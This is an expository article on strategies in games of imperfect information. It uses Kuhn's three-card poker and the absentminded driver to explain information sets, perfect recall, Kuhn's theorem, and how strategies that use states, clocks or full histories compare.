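# Strategies that depend only on information states in games of imperfect information

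## What is an information state, and what is a strategy?

In a game of imperfect information, a player who has to move may not know everything that has happened so far. For example, a card player sees her own hand and the bets but not the other hands. Game theorists group together the situations in which a player may have to move but which she cannot tell apart, and they call each group an information state. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a state-based strategy, assigns one action, or one lottery over actions, to each information state. The player follows the same instruction whenever she is in that state, regardless of when or how she reached it. How much she loses by playing this way depends on how much of the past the state records.

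### A poker game with three cards

Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. It is still a standard classroom example, and Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, gives its rules in modern poker terms. Two players each put in an ante of $1. A dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and privately deals one card to each player. Player 1 then checks (adds no money) or bets $1. If she bets, Player 2 can fold and lose his ante, or call by adding $1, in which case the player with the higher card wins. If she checks, Player 2 can also check, and the player with the higher card wins the other's ante, or he can bet $1. Player 1 acts a second time only if Player 2 bets after her check. She can then fold and lose $1, or call and win or lose $2.

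The game tree shows every way a hand can go. Chance moves first, at the root, choosing one of six deals with probability 1/6 each, and the branches after each deal are the players' possible actions. A history is the sequence of all moves, including chance moves, from the root to some point in the tree. It is terminal if the hand is over. Each deal has five possible betting sequences, so the tree has thirty terminal histories, and each one determines both players' payoffs. For example, if Player 1 holds the King, Player 2 holds the Queen, and the betting goes check, bet, call, then Player 1 gets +2 and Player 2 gets −2.

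A player has to act at 24 of the other histories. Each player sees only his or her own card and the betting, so these 24 histories fall into 12 information states, six per player, with two histories in each. For example, a Player 1 who holds the Queen cannot tell whether Player 2 has the Jack or the King, either at the start or after she has checked and he has bet. In a game tree, information states are usually called "information sets".

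Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, write the one-player case formally as a list of five objects:

- a finite set of histories, which contains every initial segment of each of its members
- a payoff for each terminal history
- the set of histories after which chance moves
- the probabilities of chance's moves
- a partition of the remaining histories into information sets

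With more players, each has their own partition. All histories in one information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the available actions. A pure strategy is a function f that assigns an action f(h) to every history h at which the player moves, with f(h) = f(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set.

In the poker game, suppose Player 1 has checked with the Queen and now faces a bet. She would like to call and win $2 if Player 2 holds the Jack, and to fold and save $1 if he holds the King. The rule doesn't allow a strategy that does this, so she must either call in both cases or fold in both.

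### The record and perfect recall

A player's record at a given point in the game is the sequence of information states she has passed through and the actions she took there. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the player's "experience", and Farina calls it the "trace". When Player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, her record is "Queen at the start", "check", "Queen facing a bet".

A player has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information state have the same record, so that she can infer from the state everything she has seen and done. Kuhn introduced the condition in 1953, writing that the rules allow each player to "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". Later authors defined it in other ways, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, proved that the best-known definitions are equivalent. They also found a test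 that doesn't refer to memory, in which each choice is the set of complete plays that remain possible after it. Perfect recall holds if and only if any two choices of the same player either share no plays or one contains the other. In the poker game, "check with the Queen" contains "call with the Queen", which shares no plays with "check with the Jack".

Perfect information is a much stronger property than perfect recall. It means that every information state contains a single history, so the player always knows every earlier move, including those of chance and of her opponents. A state with one history can have only one record, so perfect information implies perfect recall. The converse is false. In three-card poker, neither player forgets anything, but neither knows the other's card. Farina considers a variant in which the dealer also tells Player 1 what Player 2 holds. This removes only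 Player 1's uncertainty, and both players have perfect recall in both games.

Perfect recall fails when a player forgets something she once knew. Suppose Player 1 looks at her card, makes her first decision, hands the card back to the dealer face down, and has forgotten it by the time she acts again. Her three second-round states merge into one, "I checked and he bet", which contains six histories and three different records. The game now fails Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's test, because the choice "call" overlaps with "check with the Queen" and neither contains the other. We will use this version of the game again below.

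### Randomising before play or during it

Poker players who never vary their play are easy to beat, so strategies need room for chance. There are two places to put it.

A player using a mixed strategy draws one pure strategy at random before play starts and follows it throughout. Player 1 has two actions at each of six states, so she has 64 pure strategies, but many of these differ only in what they prescribe for situations that her own earlier choice rules out. Kuhn drops the duplicates, which leaves three options for each card (bet, check and later fold, or check and later call) and therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. A mixed strategy over these plans takes 26 independent numbers to describe.

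A behaviour strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information state, and the player draws independently from it each time she reaches that state. It is therefore the randomised form of a state-based strategy. Player 1 needs six numbers to specify one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Kuhn found all the equilibria of his game, and they are much easier to read as behaviour strategies. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, he bets with a King, checks with a Queen, and bets with a Jack one time in three. Facing a bet, he calls with a King, folds a Jack, and calls with a Queen one time in three. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies. She can bet the King at the start with any probability γ, as long as she also bluffs with the Jack with probability γ/3 and, having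 checked the Queen, calls a bet with probability γ/3 + 1/3. At equilibrium, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand.

Suppose Player 1 has checked with the Queen and Player 2 has bet. Player 2 always bets the King and bets the Jack one time in three, so he holds the King three times out of four when he bets. Calling is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 to Player 1, and folding is also worth −1, so she can choose between them at random in an equilibrium.

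### Kuhn's theorem

In this game, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, even though a mixed strategy takes twenty-six numbers to specify and a behaviour strategy takes only six. Kuhn proved the general result in 1953, and *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) gives both halves of it. If a player has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that reaches every point of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Conversely, if every mixed strategy has such an equivalent, and every decision offers at least two actions, then the game has perfect recall. Most textbooks prove only the first half.

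The proof builds the behaviour strategy out of conditional probabilities. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a weight. For an information state I, let W(I) be the total weight of the pure strategies that allow play to reach I, meaning that none of their earlier instructions leads away from it. Let W(I, a) be the weight of those among them that also choose action a at I. The behaviour strategy takes a with probability

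b(a | I) = W(I, a) / W(I),

and where W(I) is zero any lottery will do. Now follow a path on which the player passes through states I₁, I₂, …, I_L and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, a_L. Her contribution to the probability of this path is the product

W(I₁, a₁)/W(I₁) × W(I₂, a₂)/W(I₂) × … × W(I_L, a_L)/W(I_L).

The plans that allow I₂ are those that allow I₁ and choose a₁ there. So W(I₁, a₁) equals W(I₂), and each numerator cancels the next denominator. No earlier choice by the player could have prevented I₁, so W(I₁) is 1. The product therefore reduces to W(I_L, a_L), the same probability that the mixed strategy contributes.

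One of Kuhn's optimal mixed strategies is an example of this cancellation. It puts weight ½ on a plan that bets the King at once, and a total weight of ½ on two plans that check the King and call if the opponent bets. The matching behaviour strategy checks the King with probability ½. If the opponent then bets, it calls with probability ½ ÷ ½ = 1, because the plans that could have led to that state have a total weight of ½ and all of them call. Against an opponent who bets, the player therefore checks and calls with probability ½ × 1 = ½, the same as under the mixed strategy.

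The definition of W(I) relies on perfect recall. The formula makes sense only if the same plans allow every history in I, so that the ratio does not depend on which history the player is at. Foo and Schipper state this step as a separate lemma that, with perfect recall, all histories in a state require the same earlier actions at the same earlier states, so any plan that allows one of these histories allows them all.

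In the forgetful version of the poker game this step fails. Suppose Player 1 tosses a coin before the deal. On heads she bets the Jack and the Queen, checks the King, and calls any bet. On tails she bets the Queen and the King, checks the Jack, and folds to any bet. At the merged state "I checked and he bet", the ratio for calling is 1 at the histories where she held the King and 0 at those where she held the Jack. A behaviour strategy must use one number at all these histories, and any number between 0 and 1 makes her fold some Kings and call with some Jacks, which the coin-toss strategy never does. Remembering the coin toss lets her recover what she forgot, because if it came up heads, she can infer that a card she checked was the King. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* treats this effect in general. When perfect recall fails, a mixed strategy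 can contain information that the information sets leave out.

The failure can occur with only one player and two choices. Suppose she picks left or right, forgets what she picked, and picks again. By tossing a coin in advance, she can play left-left half the time and right-right half the time, but she can't produce this distribution by randomizing independently at each choice. If p and q are her two probabilities of going left, avoiding both mismatched outcomes requires p(1 − q) = 0 and (1 − p)q = 0, so p and q must be both 0 or both 1. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses a one-player tree with this unreachable distribution as its counterexample. Nash and Shapley, who analysed a three-person poker game with behaviour probabilities, noted early on that the method would be illegitimate if a player's information did not keep growing.

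Converting a behaviour strategy into a mixed one is easier. The player makes all her draws in advance, one for each information state, and writes the results down as a plan. Sakos (2025) shows in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* that the probability of each plan is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. This works without perfect recall too, except under absentmindedness, where one play passes through the same information state more than once. Sakos also explains that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, by Nash's theorem, and that under perfect recall Kuhn's theorem converts it into one in behaviour strategies.

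### Three meanings of "information state"

So far, "information state" has meant an information set in a game tree. The term has two other common uses, and results about one do not automatically apply to the others.

In a game on a graph, play moves among a fixed collection of positions and may return to the same one many times. Before each move the player receives an observation, such as the colour of the current position, and this observation is the information state. It need not include anything about the past. In a friendly game of chess, as Battigalli and Generoso (2021) describe it in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, the players see the board and the latest move, and they have to remember anything else about the past. An online platform also displays the full log of moves. A player who decides from the board alone uses the current observation, and one who consults the log uses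 the record, or most of it. Battigalli and Generoso object that information sets mix what the rules reveal to a player with what she remembers, and they propose describing the two separately. On their account, an information partition has perfect recall if and only if some flow of messages to players with perfect memory could produce it.

The term can also mean a summary that the player computes from her record, such as a card counter's running total or the ¾ probability, worked out above, that a bet comes from the King. LaValle (2020), in *Information States in Game Trees*, similarly derives the states of a tree from the sequences of actions that the players have taken. A summary leaves out detail, and whether the player ever needs that detail depends on the game and the summary.

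### When the restriction costs something

Under perfect recall, each information state corresponds to exactly one record, so a rule that assigns an action to every record is equivalent to one that assigns an action to every state. The player therefore loses nothing by basing her actions only on her state. By Kuhn's theorem, choosing a strategy at random before the game wouldn't help her either.

LaValle's "open-loop" model is at the other extreme. Players learn nothing about any action during the game and cannot remember even their own, so their information state is only the current stage. With two actions at each of k stages, a player has 2^k pure strategies. Describing a mixed strategy therefore takes 2^k − 1 numbers, while describing a behaviour strategy takes k. For ten stages, that is 1,023 numbers against 10, and this time the extra numbers allow patterns of play that no behaviour strategy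 can produce.

The forgetful poker game falls in between, and the loss there is easy to state in dollars. Suppose Player 2 plays by a crude rule, betting after every check and folding only the Jack when Player 1 bets. Player 1's average winnings are then as follows.

| Her card | Check, then fold | Check, then call | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Queen | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| King | −1 | +2 | +1½ |

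If she may use her whole record, she folds the Jack and calls with the other two cards, which earns (−1 + 0 + 2)/3, or a third of a dollar per hand. A state-based strategy must treat all three cards alike at the second decision. If she always calls, her best payoffs with the Jack, Queen and King are −2, 0 and +2. If she always folds, she does best to bet the Queen and the King at the start, and her payoffs are −1, −½ and +1½. Both average zero. Choosing randomly between calling and folding cannot do better, because her expected payoff is then a weighted average of what she gets by always calling and by always folding. Her best state-based strategy therefore earns a third of a dollar less per hand than she could earn by remembering her card.

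## How do state-based strategies differ from strategies that use the clock or the whole record?

A player can act on the current information state alone, on that state and a clock, or on the whole record. The three kinds of strategy are easiest to compare when each is written as a function.

### Three classes of strategy

Let O be the set of information states, A the set of actions, and Δ(A) the set of lotteries over actions.

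- A state-based strategy is a function f from O to Δ(A).
- A time-indexed strategy is a function g from pairs (o, t) to Δ(A), where o is an information state and t is the stage number.
- A history-based strategy is a function q from records o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₜ to Δ(A).

The names for these strategies vary by field. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, call state-based strategies "stationary" and time-indexed ones "Markov". Work on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a single agent acts on incomplete observations of a changing world, usually starts with history-based strategies. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a policy as a strategy of this kind.

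Every state-based strategy is also a time-indexed strategy, and every time-indexed strategy is also a history-based one. Any state-based f gives a time-indexed strategy g(o, t) = f(o), which ignores t. Any time-indexed g gives a history-based strategy q(o₁a₁…oₜ) = g(oₜ, t), because a player can count the states in her record to find t and read off the last one, oₜ. Against given opponents, a player can therefore do at least as well with a larger class of strategies.

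She can do strictly better, as two small games from Le Roux (2019), in *Time-aware uniformization of winning strategies*, show. In one of them a single player picks 0 or 1 at every stage, forever, and wins if she picks each number infinitely often. Her information state is how many 1s she has picked so far. Suppose she follows a deterministic state-based strategy and at some point picks 0. The count does not change, so she is in the same state at the next stage and picks 0 again, and so on forever. She therefore picks 1 at every stage or only finitely often, and loses either way. With a clock she wins by picking 0 at odd stages and 1 at even ones. (Tossing a fair coin at every stage would also win, with probability 1, but Le Roux considers only deterministic strategies.)

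In the other game a clock is not enough. An opponent picks 0 or 1, and the player must then pick the opposite number twice. Her information state is the sum of the opponent's number and the numbers she has picked herself. At her first decision the sum is the opponent's number, so she knows what to pick. At her second decision the sum is 1 whichever number the opponent chose, so no deterministic time-indexed strategy wins against both choices. A player who uses the whole record can look back at the first sum and win.

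### Counting the strategies

Suppose a player has three possible observations, two actions and ten stages, and that any observation can follow any other. A deterministic state-based strategy picks one action for each observation, so there are 2³ = 8 such strategies. A time-indexed strategy picks an action for each observation at each stage. That is 3 × 10 = 30 choices, which gives 2³⁰ strategies, a little over a billion. If the action can depend on the whole sequence of observations, the strategy must pick one for each of the 3 sequences of length one, the 9 of length two, and so on up to the 59,049 of length ten. That makes 88,572 sequences and 2^88,572 strategies, a number with 26,663 digits.

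This last count leaves out the player's own actions. As *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains, a deterministic strategy allows only one action after each sequence of observations, so the player can work out what she did from what she saw. If she randomises, she can't, and her strategy may need a separate probability distribution over actions for each full record. With two actions, one number describes each distribution.

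| Class | Deterministic strategies, 10 stages | Deterministic strategies, 11 stages | Numbers describing a randomised strategy, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Time-indexed | 2³⁰ | 2³³ | 30 |
| History-based | 2^88,572 | 2^265,719 | 36,279,705 |

Published formulas can differ by a stage. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also counts the empty sequence and stops one observation earlier, which gives 2^29,524 strategies for the same numbers. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) counts instructions for full records, even those containing actions that the strategy itself would never take. On either count the number of history-based strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. (Having fewer strategies to search does not by itself make the best one easier to compute.)

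### What the player has to carry

A player with a state-based strategy needs neither a clock nor a memory. In the example above, she could write her strategy on a card in three lines, and those lines would be enough even if play never ended. A time-indexed strategy for endless play may need a new line for every observation at every stage. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) rules out arbitrary time-indexed strategies for learning algorithms because they have infinitely many parameters, and proposes periodic ones instead. A strategy with period L repeats its instructions every L stages, so with three observations it needs 3L lines.

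A longer period can do worse than a shorter one. Suppose a player always sees the same thing and earns a point for going left at odd stages and right at even ones. With period 1 she earns half the points, and with period 2 she can earn all of them. With period 3 she again earns only half, because each action in her cycle falls on odd and even stages equally often. A longer period is guaranteed to do at least as well only if it is a multiple of the shorter one.

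*The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) uses one scheme to describe clocks and other kinds of memory in games on graphs. A memory consists of a set of memory states, a starting state, and a rule for updating the state after each move. A state-based strategy uses a single memory state. A clock uses the states 0, 1, 2, … and adds one after every move.

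A clock has infinitely many memory states, but the player cannot choose what it stores. As *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) points out, this is why time-indexed strategies do not include all finite-memory strategies. In Le Roux's game of opposites, one bit recording the opponent's number is enough to win, and a clock does not help. Bose and colleagues study games on infinite graphs with finitely many moves at each position, in which a player tries to bring her average payoff arbitrarily close to zero, or above it, again and again. By contrast, if she can win such a game, she can win it with a clock, but in some of these games no finite memory is enough.

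The modeller can also move the memory into the game. If each position of a new game is a position of the old one paired with a memory state, a player can win the old game with that memory exactly when she can win the new one with none. For example, adding a visible stage number to each position turns every time-indexed strategy into a state-based one. Similarly, a modeller can turn a game with observations into a game tree, which *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) treats as a representation derived from the observation-based game. If the tree gives each record its own information set, every history-based strategy for the original game is a state-based strategy for the tree. Calling a strategy state-based therefore makes sense only relative to a particular description of the game.

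### When a clock adds nothing

If a player can reach each state at only one stage, she can infer the stage from the state. Bose and colleagues prove that she then doesn't need the clock, because she can use that stage wherever her strategy requires the clock reading.

Three-card poker is a case of this, since every information state shows the betting so far. The version in which Player 1 forgets her card before she acts again is another. Her state "I checked and he bet" always comes exactly two moves after the deal, so a clock would not help her recover any of the third of a dollar per hand that she loses by forgetting.

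A clock can be useless even when the player needs unlimited memory. In one game that Bose and colleagues describe, an opponent names any whole number and the player has to answer with a larger one. She always answers after exactly one move, so the clock reads the same whatever number he named. No finite memory can store every number he might name. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) gives an example with chance moves in which the position already shows the step count, but optimal play still requires memory.

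A clock helps only if the player can reach the same state at different stages and has a reason to act differently there. A fixed end to the game often gives her such a reason. Hansen and colleagues consider stochastic games, in which both players see the current state but choose their actions simultaneously. If the game lasts n stages, optimal strategies can depend on both the state and the number of stages left, because a player gains less from giving up immediate payoff for a better position when fewer stages remain. If the game goes on forever and payoffs shrink by a constant factor per stage, the trade-off between present and future is the same at every stage, and each player has an optimal state-based strategy.

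### Keeping the time secret

A clock can also give a player information that the game was meant to withhold. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015) give an example in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*. A coin toss decides which of two players goes first, and each player in turn guesses whether she was first, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each player has one information set, which contains both possibilities, so she earns ½ on average whatever she does. Both players have perfect recall, since neither moves more than once. But if the organiser tosses the coin at noon, asks one player at 12:01 and the other at 12:02, and both know the schedule, a player with a watch can guess correctly every time.

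No schedule avoids this completely. Each player would have to move at the same time however the coin fell, but Player 1 has to move before Player 2 if it fell one way and after her if it fell the other way. Jakobsen and colleagues give a general test, in which each information set is shrunk to a single point and arrows show which set can follow which. A schedule that reveals nothing exists if and only if the arrows never form a loop. In the guessing game they do form one, from Player 1 to Player 2 and back.

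The organiser can come close by picking a random whole number i from 1 to 100 and asking the players at minutes i and i + 1. A player asked at minute 1 knows she is first, and one asked at minute 101 knows she is second, but at any other minute the time carries no information. So with probability 98/100, neither player learns anything from the time. Every game has approximate schedules of this kind, but in some games they are impractically long. For any number r there is a game in which keeping the leak below a small ε takes at least 2^2^…^(1/ε) units of time, a tower of exponents r levels high.

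Much of the theory of infinite games avoids the problem by assuming that a player can always tell apart two histories of different lengths. This assumption, which Le Roux calls "time awareness", rules out the guessing game, where each player's information set contains two histories, one a move longer than the other. It is stricter than a secret schedule requires. For example, if Player 1 moves only when the coin lands heads, and then always before Player 2, the organiser can make Player 2 wait just as long when it lands tails. She then can't learn the result from her watch, even though the histories in her information set differ in length.

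### When a winner can act alike at equivalent histories

One can describe all three classes by saying which histories a player must treat alike. Under a state-based strategy she acts alike at any two histories that end in the same information state. Under a time-indexed strategy the histories must also have the same length, and under a history-based strategy they must give her the same record. Le Roux asks when an equivalence of this kind costs a winning player nothing. The games in question last forever, have no chance moves, and end in a win for one player and a loss for the other. Suppose Player 1 has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, and that she may base it on everything he has done. Le Roux proves that she also has a winning strategy that prescribes the same action at equivalent histories, provided three conditions hold:

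- Equivalent histories have equal length.
- If two histories are equivalent, they stay equivalent when the same moves follow both.
- Take a winning play and any other play. If every initial part of the winning play has a continuation equivalent to an equally long initial part of the other, then the other play is winning too.

If the equivalence also satisfies perfect recall, meaning that equivalent histories were equivalent at every earlier stage, the last condition simplifies to requiring that any two plays equivalent at every stage have the same winner.

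The proof is easiest with perfect recall. Player 1 puts the opponent's possible actions in a fixed order. After each round, she pretends that he took the first action in this order that would have led to an equivalent history. She then follows her original winning strategy as if the pretended moves were real. Equivalent histories produce the same pretended moves, so she acts the same way after them. The real play stays equivalent to the pretended one because equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same moves follow. Her original strategy wins the pretended play, so she also wins the real one. Without perfect recall, the proof is harder because she may have to revise the moves she pretended earlier.

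The theorem does not apply to most hidden information that matters. Suppose the opponent secretly picks 0 or 1, and Player 1 has to guess the number and then learns whether she was right. If she could see the number, she would win by naming it. When it is hidden, the two histories are equivalent before her guess, but after the same guess one is a win and the other a loss, and she can tell which. This violates the condition on adding the same moves, and she has no winning strategy that acts alike at both histories. A poker player facing a hidden card is in a similar position. Le Roux's conditions together imply that two equivalent histories followed by the same moves always have the same winner, so under the theorem a player can ignore only details that don't affect who wins.

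Suppose every move in a graph game has a colour and the sequence of colours alone determines the winner. Le Roux shows that a player who can win can do so knowing only the current position and the colours so far, however complicated the rule for winning is. In an energy game, each move adds to or drains a reserve that the player must keep from going negative. There, it is enough for her to know the time, the position and the level of the reserve.

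Because of its equal-length condition, the theorem doesn't cover state-based strategies in games where positions recur at different stages, but such strategies can still be enough to win. In parity games, which computer scientists use to check that software meets its specification, a player who can win at all can win by looking only at the current position. The same is true in energy games where the players take turns, and she can ignore both the time and the reserve level.

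A strategy that must treat more histories alike can even need more memory. In another of Le Roux's examples, Player 1 wins if her third action copies the opponent's first, or if his first two actions are 0 then 1, or 1 then 0. She can win by remembering only his first action. If she must act the same way after both of these sequences, she has to keep track of both his actions to recognise them.

### Observations or indistinguishability

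Modellers commonly specify what a player can tell apart either by listing the observations she receives or by stating directly which pairs of histories she cannot distinguish. *Observation and Distinction* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2021) compares the two methods for players who have both a clock and perfect recall.

A player's imperfect information can be described by what the player observes or by which histories the player cannot tell apart. In the abstract, the two descriptions are equivalent. Given the observations, two histories are indistinguishable if they produce the same sequence of observations. Given the indistinguishable pairs, the observation at each history can be the name of its information set. But this may take infinitely many names, so the two models differ when they are restricted to finite machines. In the observation model, the machine reads the moves one by one and shows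 the player one of finitely many symbols after each. In the indistinguishability model, the machine reads two histories side by side and accepts the pair if the player cannot tell them apart. Berwanger and Doyen prove that the indistinguishability model is strictly more expressive. Any observation machine can be converted to an indistinguishability machine by running two copies in parallel and rejecting the pair of histories as soon as their symbols differ, but some indistinguishability machines cannot be converted to observation machines.

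The counterexample has three moves, a, b and c. The player cannot distinguish two histories of the same length as long as neither contains a c, but once a c occurs she knows the entire history. A machine with four states can check whether two histories are indistinguishable, since it needs to track only whether they have differed and whether a c has occurred. When c first occurs after n other moves, there are 2ⁿ possible pasts, and the player would have to receive a different observation symbol for each. That takes 1,024 symbols after ten moves and more than a million after twenty, so no finite set of symbols is large enough for every n.

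A finite observation machine exists if and only if there is a fixed limit on how many information sets can directly follow any one information set. Berwanger and Doyen give an algorithm that checks whether such a limit exists. Even when the machine exists, it can be very large. If the player learns nothing until move k and then sees the whole history, a machine that compares histories needs about 2k states, while one that produces observations needs 2ᵏ.

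The extra expressive power has practical uses. Doyen (2024), in *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular*, mentions protocols in which each participant passes on everything she knows, which no finite list of observations can describe. But it can also remove an advantage of state-based strategies, which a player can always write as a finite table when there are finitely many observations. In the game with a, b and c, any list of observations that captures what she knows is infinite, so a table with one line per observation would be infinite too.

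## What does a single player lose, and does randomising win any of it back?

The poker player who forgets her card before her second decision loses a third of a dollar per hand, and choosing at random between calling and folding recovers none of it, because randomising cannot replace information she has forgotten. In some other games, randomising does help a player with a poor memory, as it can when she doesn't know whether she has already made the decision in front of her.

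### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate the second kind of forgetting with a man who sits in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. They therefore form a single information state, and a drive that continues past the first junction enters it twice. This is absentmindedness, and the driver knows in the bar that he suffers from it.

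The driver has two deterministic state-based plans. If he exits whenever he sees a junction, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he always continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Neither plan takes him home, because that requires continuing at the first junction and exiting at the second.

Now suppose he tosses a fair coin at each junction. Half the time he takes the first exit, a quarter of the time he gets home, and a quarter of the time he reaches the motel. His average payoff is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25, which is already better than 1. More generally, if he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

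V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V = 4/3. With this plan, his chances are 3/9 of taking the first exit, 2/9 of getting home and 4/9 of reaching the motel. With a fair coin he gets home slightly more often, but he also ends up in the dangerous area half the time.

A driver who could count junctions would continue at the first, exit at the second and get 4. A driver who forgets and doesn't randomise can get at most 1, a loss of 3 points, and the best randomised strategy recovers only a third of a point.

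To gain from randomising, the driver has to do it on the road. If he tosses the coin in the bar and then either always exits or always continues, he gets a weighted average of 0 and 1, which is never more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that for any lone decision maker, with or without perfect recall, a mixed strategy never does better than the best of the pure strategies it chooses among. Drawing the probability p at random in the bar doesn't help either, since his payoff is then an average of values of V(p), none of which exceeds 4/3.

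*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference in a graph of which variables influence which. In the driver's graph, one decision rule has an arrow to each junction, and each arrow stands for a separate random draw from that rule. The draws are independent, so he sometimes acts differently at two junctions he cannot tell apart.

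Randomising does not help every absentminded driver. Suppose home is worth b and the motel c, with the first exit still worth 0. Then V(p) = bp(1 − p) + cp², and its slope at p = 1 is 2c − b. The driver gains by sometimes exiting if b is more than 2c. Otherwise he should always continue. If the motel is worth 1, randomising helps only when home is worth more than 2.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three visits to the same state. Put in terms of the highway, the first two exits are worth 0, the third is worth 10, and passing all three is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p) + p³, which is largest at p = 20/27, or about 0.74. The driver then gets about 1.83, compared with 1 for always continuing and 10 for a driver who can count the exits.

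Absentmindedness need not involve memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but cannot work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also describe an interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share interests and act on different occasions. The organisation either has to keep their instructions simple or cannot pass messages between them.

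### When randomising can help

Kuhn's 1953 definition of a game excluded absentmindedness. As Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, explain, he required that no play of the game pass through the same information set twice. Isbell dropped this requirement in 1957. He called games that satisfy it "linear" and the wider class "nonlinear", and he proved that a lone decision maker can gain from randomising only in a nonlinear game. Piccione and Rubinstein give the result in two parts:

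- Without absentmindedness, for every behaviour strategy there is a pure strategy that earns at least as much.
- With absentmindedness, there are payoffs for the same tree under which some behaviour strategy earns more than every pure strategy.

To prove the first part, pick one information state I and hold the player's lotteries at all other states fixed. A play passes through I at most once, so the probability of any ending contains at most one factor from her lottery there. If b(a) is the probability that she takes action a at I, her expected payoff has the form

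Σₐ b(a)γₐ + γ,

where none of the numbers γₐ and γ depends on what she does at I. The sum is a weighted average of the γₐ, so she loses nothing by putting all the weight on the action with the largest one. She then does the same at the next state, and continues until no lotteries are left.

This argument fails for the driver because his probability p enters the payoff twice, as p² and p(1 − p). His payoff is therefore a curve rather than a straight line, and it can peak between p = 0 and p = 1. According to Tewolde and colleagues, a lone player's expected payoff is always a polynomial in her action probabilities, and absentmindedness at a state raises its degree in the probabilities for that state. Conversely, any problem of maximising a polynomial over a set of lotteries corresponds to a decision problem of this kind.

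The second part needs only one example for each tree. If a play can visit a state twice, some ending requires one action on the first visit and a different action on the second. Suppose that ending has payoff 1 and all others have payoff 0. A pure strategy never reaches it, because it prescribes the same action on both visits, but a behaviour strategy that gives every action some probability sometimes does. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) describes a small game of this type, called the "D.U.I. game", in which a player who observes nothing has to take two different actions in the right order. Every pure or mixed strategy fails, while tossing a fair coin at each step succeeds one time in four.

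Isbell's result also applies against opponents whose strategies are fixed, since the player can treat their moves as chance moves. This is why randomising didn't help the forgetful poker player against an opponent who followed a crude rule. Against opponents who adapt to her strategy, she may need to randomise to stay unpredictable.

A lone player loses nothing just by forgetting her own earlier choice. In the game where she picks left or right twice and forgets her first pick, suppose she earns 1 if the two choices match. She can plan to go left both times, then infer her first choice from the plan when she makes the second. Two independent coin tosses would match only half the time. No opponent can exploit her predictability, so she doesn't need the even split that behaviour strategies cannot produce.

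### The value of recall

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player loses by forgetting. They start from a game with imperfect recall and build a second one with the same tree and the same payoffs. In the second game, each of the player's information states splits into smaller ones, and two histories stay together only if they give her the same record. She now remembers everything she once knew, but learns nothing new. For a single player who chooses the best available strategy, the value of recall is

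best expected payoff in the second game ÷ best expected payoff in the original game.

For the driver, this is 4 ÷ 4/3 = 3.

Splitting the states further than perfect recall requires would count information the player never had as a benefit of memory. In one example from Berker and colleagues, the player earns 2/3 in the original game, 3/2 with perfect recall, and 2 if she can also see a chance move that she never sees in the original game. The value of recall is the ratio of 3/2 to 2/3, which is 9/4. Using the payoff of 2 would incorrectly give 3.

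The distinction depends on how the modeller writes down the game. Berker and colleagues show that the modeller can add a dummy step before each decision, at which the player sees exactly where she is but has only one available action. She then forgets what she saw and makes the real decision with the same information as before. Her best payoff doesn't change, but giving her perfect recall would now give her perfect information, because she would remember what she saw at the dummy step.

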